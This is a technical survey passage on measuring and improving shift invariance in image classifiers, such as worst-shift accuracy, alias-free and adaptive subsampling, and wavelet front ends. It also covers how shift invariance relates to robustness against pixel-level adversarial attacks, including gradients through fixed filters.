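A translation test moves each test picture by known amounts and records what happens to its label. Let Sᵤx be the picture x moved by an offset u, let R be the set of offsets under test, and let ĥ(x) be the label that the whole system gives to x. Three numbers summarise the result:

- Clean accuracy is the share of unmoved pictures that get the right label.
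- Consistency is the share of pictures for which ĥ(Sᵤx) = ĥ(Sᵥx), where u and v are random offsets from R. The label need not be right.
- Worst-shift accuracy is the share of pictures for which ĥ(Sᵤx) is the right label for every u in R. One bad position is enough to fail a picture.

Worst-shift accuracy also measures resistance to an attacker who can only shift the image. This attack needs no gradients or knowledge of the filters, so gradient masking cannot inflate the score. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) gives the example of a person who keeps moving in front of a face scanner until it reports a match.

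The full procedure is:

1. Choose the offsets. All whole-pixel offsets of up to m pixels in each direction make (2m + 1)² positions, which is 9 for m = 1 and 441 for m = 10.
2. Choose what happens at the edges. A circular shift brings the pixels that leave on one side back in on the other. A crop cuts the test picture from a larger one and moves the window.
3. Measure clean accuracy, then consistency, then worst-shift accuracy.
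4. Repeat the last two with offsets of a fraction of a pixel.
5. Run the same tests on the same back end without the front end, after identical training.

### Choices that flatter a model

Consistency can be high even when worst-shift accuracy is low. Suppose every picture gets the right label at 99 positions out of 100 and a wrong one at the other. Two random positions then agree about 98% of the time, but worst-shift accuracy is zero. Real networks show a smaller gap. Michaeli and Soudry tested XCiT-Nano, a small transformer classifier, on ImageNet. A random whole-pixel shift left its label unchanged for 83.7% of pictures. When an attacker could choose among 169 offsets of up to six pixels, its accuracy fell from 70.4% to 50.9%.

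Consistency also doesn't measure whether the label is right. A classifier that labels every image "cat" scores 100%. In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) turned the CIFAR-10 test images upside down, and one of their networks remained 100% consistent, but its accuracy was 44.79%.

The range and spacing of the offsets matter as much as the measure. In tests by Michaeli and colleagues, ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, had a worst-shift accuracy of 76.63% on whole-pixel offsets of up to 31 pixels. Half-pixel spacing over nearly the same range gave the attacker about four times as many positions, and accuracy fell to 73.65%. A short range or a coarse grid therefore makes a network look more robust than it is.

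Which method performs best can depend on how the test handles image edges. Circular shifts isolate the effect of the network's own layers, because no pixels enter or leave the image. But real camera images don't wrap around, and the network's convolutions must also wrap at the borders for the guarantees to hold. Crops are closer to real use. ImageNet tests commonly cut a 224-pixel window from a 256-pixel picture, which leaves 16 pixels of movement on each side. CIFAR-10 pictures have no such margin, so Chaman and Dokmanić added three pixels of zeros around each one before cropping.

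They compared ordinary subsampling with blurring and with adaptive polyphase sampling, which chooses its sampling grid from the picture's content. These are the consistency figures for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, without shifts in training:

| Subsampling | Circular shifts | Padded crops |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.88% | 90.81% |
| Five-pixel blur | 98.19% | 95.13% |
| Adaptive | 100% | 95.12% |

Adaptive sampling has a clear lead under circular shifts but no lead under crops, where differences at the borders spread inwards with every convolution. Even under circular shifts, the guarantee of consistency can fail if a layer has an odd width, because the wrapped image no longer fits the sampling grid. On images of 30 by 30 pixels, the adaptive network's consistency was 98.13%.

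### The back end subsamples again

A fixed front end falls short mainly because the back end undoes the shift robustness it provides. Even the undecimated transform shifts its output when the input shifts, so the label is guaranteed to stay the same only if the back end is shift-invariant.

A standard ResNet-50 halves the resolution five times, for a total stride of 2⁵ = 32. If the picture moves by 32 pixels, the last feature map moves by one cell, and averaging over the map removes the movement. With or without the front end, the network is therefore guaranteed to be invariant only to shifts that are multiples of 32 pixels along both axes, or one in 1,024 whole-pixel offsets. This guarantee assumes circular shifts, and on a 32-pixel picture a circular shift of 32 pixels changes nothing, so the guarantee covers only the unshifted picture.

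*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, by Richard Zhang, traced where VGG, an older convolutional network with five pooling layers, loses shift equivariance. Every layer before the first subsampling step was perfectly equivariant. After that step, equivariance held only for shifts by a multiple of two pixels, and each later pooling layer doubled that multiple.

Zhang's example uses the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max pooling with a window and stride of two takes the larger value in each pair, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the signal moves by one sample, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. With a stride of one, max pooling gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and each of the two earlier results contains every other entry of this sequence. Averaging the values within each result does not remove the difference, since the averages are 0.5 and 1.

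A stride does much less damage to smooth signals. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) applies the same pooling to the ramp 0, 1, 2, 3, ... and gets 1, 3, 5 before a one-sample shift and 2, 4, 6 after it. The second list is not a shifted copy of the first, so strict equivariance fails. But each new value lies halfway between two old ones, as it should, because one input sample is half a step on the coarser grid. The stripes in Zhang's example are too fine for that grid, so their pooled values change completely.

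Blurring before subsampling brings the two results closer. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, Zhang's signal gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the shift and 0.75 everywhere after it, so both now average 0.75. Chaman and Dokmanić explain why a network's output can still differ between them. Most networks apply ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If a layer subtracts 0.75 and then applies ReLU, the first signal becomes 0, 0.25, 0, 0.25 and the second becomes zero everywhere, so the averages differ again. Stronger blurring does not fix this, because even an ideal low-pass filter leaves the two subsampled signals slightly different, and ReLU sets different parts of them to zero.

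### Changes deeper in the network

The first practical repairs date from 2019, when Zhang tested blurs two, three and five pixels wide in ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Consistency rose from 89.2% to 90.0%, 90.9% and 91.3% respectively, and clean accuracy rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points. Doubling the number of layers instead added only 0.6 points of consistency. The gain from blurring was still modest, since 8.7% of shifted pairs disagreed with the widest blur, compared with 10.8% before. None of the gain came from the first convolution, which has no blur.

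Fixed blurs also gave more consistent predictions than trained ones. When Zhang let training adjust the five-pixel blur on CIFAR-10, consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3%. Training rewards correct labels but does not directly reward invariance.

In 2020, Chaman and Dokmanić introduced adaptive polyphase sampling. At a stride of two, an image has four possible sampling grids, and the method keeps the one with the largest sum of squares. In Zhang's example, the choice is between 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 1. The sums are 2 and 4, so the layer keeps the second list wherever the signal starts. ReLU then receives identical values, so it doesn't break the invariance. On ImageNet, with circular shifts of up to 32 pixels, the method raised ResNet-18's consistency from 80.39% to 100% and its clean accuracy from 64.88% to 67.05%. The network was fully consistent even before training because the invariance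 comes from the design.

That guarantee covers only whole-pixel shifts, and a moving camera rarely shifts a picture by a whole number of pixels. To simulate a shift of m/n pixels, a tester enlarges the picture n times, moves it by m samples and shrinks it again. One way to enlarge it is ideal interpolation, which reconstructs the one smooth signal that fits the samples and has no detail too fine for the grid. This matches the theory but can leave ripples around sharp edges. Another is bilinear interpolation, which averages neighbouring pixels, so a half-pixel shift turns the stripes 0, 1, 0, 1 into uniform grey. Because this method blurs the picture as well as moving it, it can hide the instability under test.

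Michaeli and colleagues in 2023, and Michaeli and Soudry in 2025, ran whole-pixel and half-pixel tests on ImageNet with circular shifts and ideal interpolation. All the figures are percentages:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Consistency, whole | Consistency, half | Worst shift, whole | Worst shift, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 82.1 | 94.8 | 92.0 | 76.6 | 73.7 |
| ConvNeXt, adaptive | 82.1 | 100.0 | 93.2 | 82.1 | 79.7 |
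| ConvNeXt, alias-free | 81.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| XCiT-Small | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 70.9 | 71.3 |
| XCiT-Small, adaptive | 81.3 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 81.3 | 78.2 |
| XCiT-Small, alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 81.3 | 81.1 |

The worst-shift columns are not comparable between ConvNeXt and XCiT because the offsets differ. For XCiT, the whole-pixel grid reaches six pixels and the half-pixel grid only three, which explains why the unmodified XCiT-Small does slightly better on the half-pixel grid.

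The half-pixel test is also too easy for adaptive sampling. All half-pixel offsets fall into four groups whose members differ by whole pixels, so an adaptive network effectively receives only four distinct inputs. Michaeli and colleagues therefore added a finer grid of shifts within a single pixel, using fractions with denominators of up to 12. On this grid, the adaptive ConvNeXt's worst-shift accuracy fell to 76.31%, below the unmodified network's 77.82%, despite its perfect consistency under whole-pixel shifts.

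The alias-free ConvNeXt kept 81.04% on every grid. It addresses the non-linear steps as well as the strides, because a step such as ReLU creates detail too fine for the grid to represent. Michaeli and colleagues replaced the usual activation with a trainable quadratic, which at most doubles the highest frequency, so the resampling around each non-linear step can remove all the aliasing, which it cannot do with ReLU.

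That work shows that blurring before any non-linear step can reduce clean accuracy. ConvNeXt begins with a strided convolution and has no non-linear step before it, so adding a blur there amounted to blurring the picture itself, and clean accuracy fell from 81.77% to 78.99%. Putting a non-linear step before the blur raised it to 81.51%. A plain wavelet front end has the same problem, because blurring its sub-bands gives the same result as taking the sub-bands of a blurred picture. Taking the magnitude of the wavelet outputs before blurring avoids this.

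In 2025, Michaeli and Soudry applied the same idea to a transformer, which was about 99% consistent under fractional circular shifts. Neither alias-free design has a guarantee for realistic shifts, but with crops moved by up to ten pixels, the alias-free ConvNeXt's worst-shift accuracy was 2.9 points higher than the unmodified network's and 2 points higher than the adaptive one's. Michaeli and Soudry found that their transformer also outperformed the unmodified and adaptive versions, and three other transformers, on crops and on bilinear shifts.

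VGG-16 ends with fully connected layers, which give each position in the feature map its own weights. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) added layers that average each feature map over all positions. On 160 ImageNet classes and shifts of up to 50 pixels, the average accuracy loss relative to the centred picture fell from 0.09 to 0.05, while mean accuracy barely changed. ResNets already end with such an average, so they have less to gain.

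Averaging did not remove the effect of stride. On handwritten digits, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues saw accuracy rise and fall as the picture moved, with peaks when the shift was a multiple of the pooling window. To fill the edges, they tiled copies of the picture into a mosaic and cut a window from it. If the copies all have the same orientation, this produces the same pixels as a circular shift, so the same caution applies to these results.

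### How much a fixed first layer contributes

The closest evidence on fixed front ends comes from the partly wavelet-based AlexNet and ResNet-34 of Leterme and colleagues, who measured how often the label changed between crops one to eight pixels apart, on a scale where the unmodified AlexNet scores 100. Lower is better:

| First layer | Blur in the network | AlexNet | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|
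| Trained filters, max pooling | No | 100.0 | 78.1 |
| Some wavelets, max pooling | No | 101.4 | 77.2 |
| Some wavelets, magnitude | No | 88.0 | 73.1 |
| Trained filters, max pooling | Yes | 63.8 | 61.2 |
| Some wavelets, max pooling | Yes | 63.1 | 65.2 |
| Some wavelets, magnitude | Yes | 69.4 | 62.5 |

Fixing the filters alone made almost no difference. Compared with max pooling on the same wavelets, taking magnitudes cut label changes by 13% in AlexNet and 5% in ResNet-34. Blurring throughout the ordinary networks cut label changes by 36% and 22%, respectively. Most of the available gain on ImageNet therefore came from deeper layers.

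The first layer mattered more on CIFAR-10's small images. On a scale where the unmodified ResNet-18 scores 100, wavelets with magnitudes reduced the flip rate to 88.8, close to the 87.7 achieved by blurring. The gap was wider in ResNet-34, with 93.0 for wavelets and 88.2 for blurring.

When the rest of AlexNet already used blurs, taking magnitudes of the wavelet channels made the network less stable than blurring those channels too, but reduced its clean error from 44.3% to 43.3%. Leterme and colleagues attribute the lower error to magnitudes preserving fine detail that blurs remove.

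The stability of magnitudes extends from single waves to whole bands of frequencies. A complex wavelet's output is a fast wave multiplied by a slowly changing envelope, and the magnitude keeps only the size of the envelope. Leterme, Polisano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps*, give a bound. If the filter passes a band of frequencies ε wide, then moving the picture by h changes the envelope f by at most

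‖Sₕf − f‖ ≤ ½ ε ‖h‖₁ ‖f‖,

where ‖h‖₁ is the horizontal distance plus the vertical distance, and must be at most π/ε. For a band of π/4 radians per pixel, a one-pixel horizontal move changes the envelope by at most 39% of its length. Halving the band halves the bound. The same work proves that max pooling approximates the magnitude for some frequencies and orientations, so part of this stability already exists in ordinary networks.

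### Training on shifted pictures

A front end also has to beat the simpler option of moving the training pictures at random. Zhang compared the two for VGG on CIFAR-10 with circular shifts. Each cell gives accuracy on randomly shifted pictures, then consistency, both in percent:

| Blur | Trained without shifts | Trained with shifts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4 / 88.1 | 93.8 / 96.6 |
| Three pixels | 91.4 / 93.9 | 93.6 / 98.0 |
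| Seven pixels | 93.0 / 98.1 | 93.2 / 98.8 |

Training on shifted pictures added 8.5 points of consistency without any change to the network. The widest blur alone added 10 points, and combining the two added 10.7. Blurring also did better in the worst-shift test, where a network with the seven-pixel blur and no shift training beat the ordinary network with shift training. But shift training alone gave the best accuracy on shifted pictures, and adding blurs slightly reduced it.

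The accuracy gains of adaptive sampling also mostly disappear in this comparison. When training included shifts, Chaman and Dokmanić measured 94.33% clean accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 94.61% for one that combined adaptive sampling with a three-pixel blur. For ResNet-50, the ordinary network scored higher, at 94.77% against 94.39%.

The case for building invariance into the network is stronger when test pictures differ from the training set. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* makes the general objection that training on shifts improves robustness to small ones but does not enforce invariance. When CIFAR-10 pictures were turned upside down, consistency under circular shifts fell from 97.84% to 84.94% for the network that Chaman and Dokmanić trained on shifts. It fell from 98.19% to 89.21% with blurring and stayed at 100% with adaptive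 sampling.

None of these studies puts an undecimated wavelet front end before a modern classifier and measures its consistency or worst-shift accuracy. The closest evidence comes from the wavelets in AlexNet and ResNet-34, but those subsample and fill only some of the channels. Those results give little reason to expect much from a front end without a magnitude step. A direct test would need four versions of one classifier: unmodified, with the front end, with blurs in the back end, and with both. All four would need the same training on random crops, and the test would need to include crops and fractional shifts as well as circular shifts. Without the blur-only version, a tester could credit the wavelets with a gain that came from the back end.

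## Whether shift invariance weakens a classifier against pixel changes

A classifier that ignores position has fewer ways to tell two pictures apart, so an attacker may need a smaller change to make it confuse them. Singla and colleagues made this argument exact for linear classifiers, which multiply each pixel by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. They proved that a shift-invariant linear classifier can separate two classes only by their mean brightness.

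### The margin theorem

The classifier computes the total w·x, where x is a picture written as a list of d pixel values and w is a list of weights scaled to length 1. Shift invariance means that the totals for all circular shifts of a picture fall on the same side of the threshold. The margin is the gap between the highest total in class A and the lowest total in class B, counting all shifts. If the threshold is in the middle of this gap, an attacker needs an ℓ2 change of at least half the margin to push a picture across the threshold.

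Write m(x) = (x₁ + … + x_d)/√d, which is the mean brightness multiplied by √d. The proof averages over shifts:

1. Add up all d shifts of x. Each pixel value visits each position once, so every entry of the sum equals x₁ + … + x_d.
2. The average total over all shifts of x is therefore m(w)·m(x).
3. Take a picture a from class A and a picture b from class B. The highest total among the shifts of a is at least their average, and the lowest among the shifts of b is at most theirs. The margin is therefore at most m(w)·(m(b) − m(a)).
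4. For weights of length 1, m(w) is at most 1, and it reaches 1 only when every weight is 1/√d. Those flat weights achieve the bound, because shifting a picture does not change its sum.

The largest possible margin is thus the gap in m between the two classes. If the classes' ranges of mean brightness overlap, no shift-invariant linear classifier separates them.

Singla and colleagues illustrate this with two grey pictures, one with a white dot (a single pixel of value 1 on a background of 0) and one with a black dot (−1) in the same place. Without shift invariance, the classifier can put all its weight on that pixel, so the totals are 1 and −1 and the margin is 2. With shift invariance, the totals are 1/√d and −1/√d, so the margin is 2/√d, which is 0.0625 for a 32 by 32 pixel picture and about 0.009 for a 224 by 224 one.

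An attacker reaches the threshold in the smaller picture by subtracting 1/1,024 from every pixel, which is about an eighth of one grey level on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The attacker has to erase the dot to defeat the classifier without shift invariance.

Most of this loss comes from linearity, though. A fully shift-invariant but non-linear rule could add the brightest pixel value to the darkest and classify the image as "white dot" if the sum is positive. To defeat this rule, an attacker has to dim the dot to 0.5 and darken another pixel to −0.5, an ℓ2 change of 0.71 whatever the size of the picture. Shift invariance alone therefore reduces the required change from 1 to 0.71, and also restricting the classifier to linear rules reduces it to 1/√d. In practice, the loss depends on which kind of rule a trained network learns.

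### Very wide networks

A second theorem by Singla and colleagues covers networks with infinitely many channels. Under standard assumptions, training such a network amounts to kernel regression, which labels a new picture z by its similarity to the training pictures. The architecture determines the similarity measure. With only two training pictures, x and −x, the label depends on whether z is more similar to x or −x.

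In a fully connected network, where every unit has its own weight for every pixel, the difference between the two similarities is 2z·x, so the classifier is linear and keeps the full margin. A convolutional network that averages over all positions compares every patch of z with every patch of x. These comparisons sum to a multiple of the product of the total brightnesses of z and x, so the network again separates the pictures by mean brightness alone.

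The proof assumes a network with two layers, no bias terms, circular convolution and a final average over all positions. It also assumes exactly two training pictures, x and its negative, where x has a non-zero mean. Practical classifiers violate most of these conditions, but small trained networks behaved as predicted on the dots. The fully connected network required an ℓ2 change close to 1 to change its prediction, and the convolutional one required about 1/√d.

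A wavelet front end that takes magnitudes does not solve the dot problem, because the white dot and the black dot have the same detail magnitudes. Subtracting 2/d from every pixel of the white-dot picture leaves those magnitudes unchanged and lowers the picture's mean brightness to that of the black-dot picture. If the front end averages over the whole picture, it then produces identical outputs for both pictures, and no back end can distinguish them. Practical scattering front ends average over small windows, so they keep more of the difference.

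### What the experiments found

Singla and colleagues attacked ordinarily trained networks with PGD under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets, using 10 steps of size ε/5 and one random start. Their most controlled test used MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits. Each network had one convolutional layer with 1,000 filters the size of the image, and the networks differed only in the amount of circular padding around it. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, so the network is fully connected, while 28 pixels of padding make it almost fully shift-invariant.

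Consistency was 18% without padding, 22% with 12 pixels of padding, 38% with 20, 71% with 24 and 98% with 28. The more shift-invariant networks were less robust to both kinds of attack. The number and size of the filters stayed the same, so differences in architecture explain little of this result.

The comparisons between larger networks pointed the same way:

| Data | Less shift-invariant, more robust | More shift-invariant, less robust |
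|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet (35% consistency), a sparse fully connected network (29%) | ResNets (over 75%) |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (78%) | Other convolutional networks (over 85%) |
| ImageNet | Two vision transformers (78% and 84%) | Two large ResNets (87% and 88%) |

These comparisons are much weaker evidence. AlexNet differs from a ResNet in depth, filter size and its fully connected layers, and transformers differ from both, so shift invariance is only one possible cause. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet and the sparse network also had lower clean accuracy than the ResNets and lost accuracy more slowly as ε grew. Robustness at large budgets can simply mean that a classifier responds weakly to its input. For example, a classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 picture the same label is perfectly shift-invariant, yet it is right 10% of the time at any ε and so beats a ResNet whose accuracy has fallen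 to zero.

The attacks also used only ten steps from one starting point. Such attacks can miss adversarial examples, and they may miss more in some architectures than in others. Grabinski (2025), in *Multifaceted Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Novel Fourier Modules*, ran a similar MNIST comparison with AutoAttack on networks with about 40,000 weights. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the convolutional network was more robust at small budgets, but the fully connected one was more robust above an ε of 0.07.

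One of Singla and colleagues' own experiments goes the other way. They built two artificial problems from signals of 2,000 samples and measured the average ℓ2 change needed to flip a label. With 50 signals per class, the results were:

| Signals | Fully connected | Shift-invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Random, mutually orthogonal | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Sine and cosine waves, odd against even frequencies | 0.129 | 0.272 |

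The shifts of one random signal spread over all 2,000 dimensions, so a shift-invariant network has to fit far more data than the 50 originals. But every shift of a wave is a combination of the sine and cosine at the same frequency, so shifting adds no new dimensions. In a further test that used only fully connected networks, the margin between the classes predicted robustness better than the number of dimensions did.

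The wave problem also shows a limit of the margin theorem. Whole-period waves have a mean of zero, so a shift-invariant linear classifier cannot separate these classes. The shift-invariant network did separate them, and fooling it took twice as large a pixel change as fooling the fully connected network. Whether shift invariance weakens a network therefore depends on what distinguishes the classes. Wavelet magnitudes measure the strength of detail at each scale, so they should suit classes that differ in texture better than classes that differ in the sign of a small spot.

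### When less aliasing helps

Networks can also become more stable under shifts without losing robustness to pixel changes. Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, replaced the subsampling steps of an 18-layer ResNet variant. Each new step takes the Fourier transform of each feature map, keeps only the frequencies the coarser grid can represent, and transforms the result back.

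On CIFAR-10, without adversarial training, shift consistency rose from 86.5% to 94.5%. Accuracy under PGD also rose, from 7.2% to 10.0% at ℓ∞ 1/255 and from 6.7% to 11.3% at ℓ2 0.5, while clean accuracy fell by less than half a point. These results contradict a general rule that greater shift consistency reduces robustness. But the ℓ∞ budget was an eighth of the usual 8/255, and the network still misclassified about nine in ten attacked images.

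The effect was much larger with a cheap form of adversarial training. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Training on FGSM examples saves most of the cost of PGD, but it is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist single-step attacks and suddenly loses its robustness to stronger ones. Grabinski and colleagues compared several subsampling methods in the same network. The AutoAttack columns give accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 after FGSM training, and all figures are percentages:

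| Subsampling | Consistency, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.5 | 0.0 | 11.1 |
| Fixed blur | 86.2 | 0.1 | 12.4 |
| Adaptive blur | 91.5 | 0.0 | 6.1 |
| Wavelet | – | 5.9 | 13.8 |
| Alias-free | 94.5 | 36.7 | 15.4 |

Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 came from avoiding the collapse in training. On CIFAR-100, where the ordinary network did not collapse, the alias-free version gained only 4.3 points. It also added little training time, taking 35 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10, compared with 27 for FGSM alone and 115 for PGD training.

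Better shift stability did not by itself make the network robust to pixel changes. Adaptive blurring raised consistency by five points on CIFAR-10 but left the network with no robust accuracy there, and it nearly halved robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. Wavelet subsampling did not reliably prevent this loss. It helped a little in this network, but a wider network using it had 0.0% robust accuracy.

Grabinski also measured aliasing directly, as the difference between a layer's subsampled output and a version without the frequencies that cause aliasing. Across publicly available CIFAR-10 models, adversarially trained networks had less aliasing, most clearly in the early layers. Catastrophic overfitting coincided with a sharp rise in aliasing. Stopping FGSM training when aliasing rose 33% above its running median gave 52.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 7.1% when training ran to the end.

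This makes aliasing a useful warning sign, but adversarial training may reduce aliasing and improve robustness separately. In Grabinski's small MNIST networks, average pooling had the most aliasing after FGSM training but still matched strided convolution in robust accuracy, at about 55% each. Results varied too much between training runs for this comparison to be conclusive.

### Larger shifts and rotations

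Several studies report a conflict between pixel robustness and what they call spatial robustness, which usually covers rotations and translations much larger than a pixel or two. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that one nearly rules out the other in an artificial task with one strong feature and many weak ones. Small changes to every pixel can corrupt all the weak features at once, so a classifier must rely on the strong feature to resist them. But a translation of up to three pixels can move the strong feature to any of 49 positions and hide it among the weak ones, so a classifier that resists translations has to ignore it. The proof assumes that the classifier can recognise the strong feature only by its position, which is seldom true of objects in photographs.

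Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, in *Can we have it all?* (2021), prove a trade-off in a different artificial task, where one feature stays in place and gives the right label with probability p. They show that no classifier can score above p against both shifts and pixel changes at once. A fair compromise is still possible, because a classifier that uses only this feature scores p on both if the pixel-change budget is too small to flip the feature. With p = 0.9, that is 90% on each.

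Their experiments found the conflict in practice. As they trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with larger and larger random translations, of up to half the picture's width, its ℓ∞ robustness fell steadily. Adversarial training with larger budgets reduced stability under translation in turn. They give the fullest figures for random rotations of up to 180 degrees, again as percentages:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on rotated pictures | Accuracy under PGD, 8/255 |
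|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9 | 34.0 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary, with rotations | 85.0 | 83.8 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 80.1 | 33.1 | 44.9 |
| Adversarial, with rotations | 54.6 | 53.7 | 32.8 |
| Both, increasing gradually | 65.0 | 61.4 | 36.0 |

Adding rotations to adversarial training lowered robust accuracy by 12 points and clean accuracy by 25. Robust accuracy was 56% of clean accuracy without rotations and 60% with them, so much of the apparent loss of robustness reflects a harder classification task. The order of training also matters. When Kamath and colleagues trained adversarially first and with rotations afterwards, robust accuracy fell to zero. Increasing the rotation range and the attack budget together recovered part of the loss on every measure. *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) also reports that training on pixel attacks and spatial attacks together, in its case smooth deformations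 of the picture, improves robustness to both.

More recent evidence favours built-in symmetry. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) added layers that are equivariant to rotation and scale, and reported higher accuracy under FGSM and PGD without adversarial training. A ten-layer network made only of equivariant layers kept 65.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at an ε of 0.01, or about 2.6/255. The main tests did not include AutoAttack. On pictures already corrupted by noise, blur or other effects, average accuracy at that ε was 7.3% for the ordinary network, 13.6% with a rotation branch and 3.0% with rotation and scale branches. The paper's theory shows that the gradient is equally large at every rotated copy of a picture, but not that it is small.

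### Testing both on one model

The shift tests and the pixel attack have to use the same trained weights. Even the comparison of subsampling methods doesn't meet this requirement, because its consistency figures come from ordinarily trained networks and its AutoAttack figures come from adversarially trained ones.

Alongside the shift measures, the builder should report robust accuracy with and without the front end at several perturbation budgets, starting well below 8/255. Ordinarily trained networks can be compared at small budgets, before their accuracy falls to zero. A builder who adds adversarial training has to rerun the shift tests.

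The term "adversarial accuracy" needs care, because Michaeli and Soudry use it for accuracy under the worst shift, with no pixel attack. A test that combines shifts with pixel changes is also worth adding, because *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) found that the damage from pixel changes adds to the damage from rotations and translations. For small translations, the tester can run the pixel attack on each allowed shift of a picture and count the picture as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly in every run.

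## Attacking through filters the attacker knows

The pixel attack in these tests has to go through the front end. A front end that only filters, adds and takes magnitudes is deterministic and has a gradient at almost every input, so PGD works on the whole system as it would on any other network. Whether the front end weakens the attack depends on what it discards and how it changes training.

### The gradient through the transform

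A linear front end multiplies the picture x by a fixed matrix W, and the back end receives the coefficients z = Wx. If pixel i rises by one, coefficient k rises by the matrix entry Wₖᵢ, and the loss rises by Wₖᵢ times its slope in that coefficient. Adding this up over all coefficients gives

∇ₓ L(g(Wx), y) = Wᵀ ∇_z L(g(z), y),

where Wᵀ is the transpose of W, the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged. The attacker computes the back end's gradient as usual and then runs the filters in reverse. For an undecimated transform, this means sliding each filter, with its coefficients in reverse order, over the gradient for its sub-band and adding up the results. A decimated transform needs one more step, which puts zeros where the dropped samples were.

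*WaveCNet* derives these transposes for the decimated transform and supplies them as layers for PyTorch, a software framework that computes gradients automatically, so an attacker can often reuse the defender's code. If a wavelet library works outside such a framework, its gradients aren't computed automatically, but the attacker can write the transpose in a few lines of code.

Take the Haar block from earlier, with 10, 10 above 2, 2, so that LL = 12, LH = 8 and the other two coefficients are zero. Suppose the back end's gradient is 0.02 for LL, −0.06 for LH, 0.01 for HL and 0.04 for HH. The top-left pixel contributes +½ to all four coefficients, so its gradient is ½(0.02 − 0.06 + 0.01 + 0.04) = 0.005. The other pixels use the same four numbers with different signs:

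| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | 0.005 | −0.045 | 0.025 | 0.055 |
| After one step of size 2 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The new coefficients are LL = 14, LH = 6, HL = 2 and HH = 2. Each has moved by 2 in the direction that raises the loss, so the predicted rise is 2 × (0.02 + 0.06 + 0.01 + 0.04) = 0.26. Calculating the rise from the pixel gradients gives the same result. PGD then clips the pixels to the budget as before, because the budget limits changes to the picture, not to the coefficients.

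Taking magnitudes adds one more application of the chain rule. A complex coefficient 3 + 4i has magnitude 5, and the magnitude's gradient there points along (0.6, 0.8). A change of length 1 in that direction raises the magnitude to 6, while a change of length 1 at right angles raises it only to about 5.1. Taking magnitudes therefore suppresses some perturbations, but the attacker can use the gradient to find those that change the magnitude most. The gradient exists everywhere except at zero, and adding a tiny constant under the square root fixes that case.

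In 2018, Oyallon and colleagues used the sign of the gradient to attack through a scattering transform. They found adversarial examples on ImageNet even though the back end was a single linear layer. The classifier that Su and Kempe tested with a noise-free scattering front end lost almost all its accuracy under PGD.

### Why a complete transform filters nothing out

In the Haar step above, the pixels changed by 2, −2, 2 and 2, and so did the coefficients. The squared changes add up to 16 in both cases. This holds for every perturbation δ if the filters are scaled so that WᵀW is the identity matrix:

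‖Wδ‖² = δᵀWᵀWδ = δᵀδ = ‖δ‖².

Orthogonal decimated wavelets preserve the ℓ2 length of a perturbation, and so do their undecimated versions once each filter is divided by √2. With three levels, the undecimated transform spreads the perturbation over ten times as many numbers but passes it to the back end with its ℓ2 length unchanged.

Since WᵀWx = x, the transpose of the wavelet transform W rebuilds the picture. A back end that applies Wᵀ and then any ordinary classifier f therefore gives every picture the same label as f does. The combined system has a wavelet front end but exactly the same adversarial examples as f. The transform alone cannot guarantee robustness, because robustness depends on which back end training finds.

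The ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest single change, can instead grow or shrink under the transform. With a budget of 8 levels, an attacker can raise all four pixels of a Haar block by 8, which raises LL by 16 and leaves the detail coefficients unchanged. Raising two of the pixels by 8 and lowering the other two by 8 changes one detail coefficient by 16 instead. Detail coefficients are usually close to zero in the smooth parts of a photograph, so a change of 16 is far larger than the values the back end normally receives there.

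A designer might respond by multiplying the finest sub-bands by 0.1. This makes both the perturbation and the image detail in them ten times smaller, and the back end can compensate by learning weights ten times larger. Removing a band's information permanently requires setting the band to zero.

### Attacks in the bands that survive

Let P be the operation that sets the discarded sub-bands to zero, so the front end is T(x) = PWx. The gradient becomes WᵀP∇_z L. P removes the gradient components for the discarded sub-bands, so PGD through the front end concentrates on the surviving bands without any change to the attack code.

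If the front end in the Haar example keeps only LL, every pixel has the gradient ½ × 0.02 = 0.01. The step raises all four pixels by 2, so LL rises by 4, twice as much as in the full attack. The predicted rise in loss is 0.08 instead of 0.26, provided the back end still responds to LL as weakly as before. A back end trained on LL alone may respond more strongly because it has no other evidence to use.

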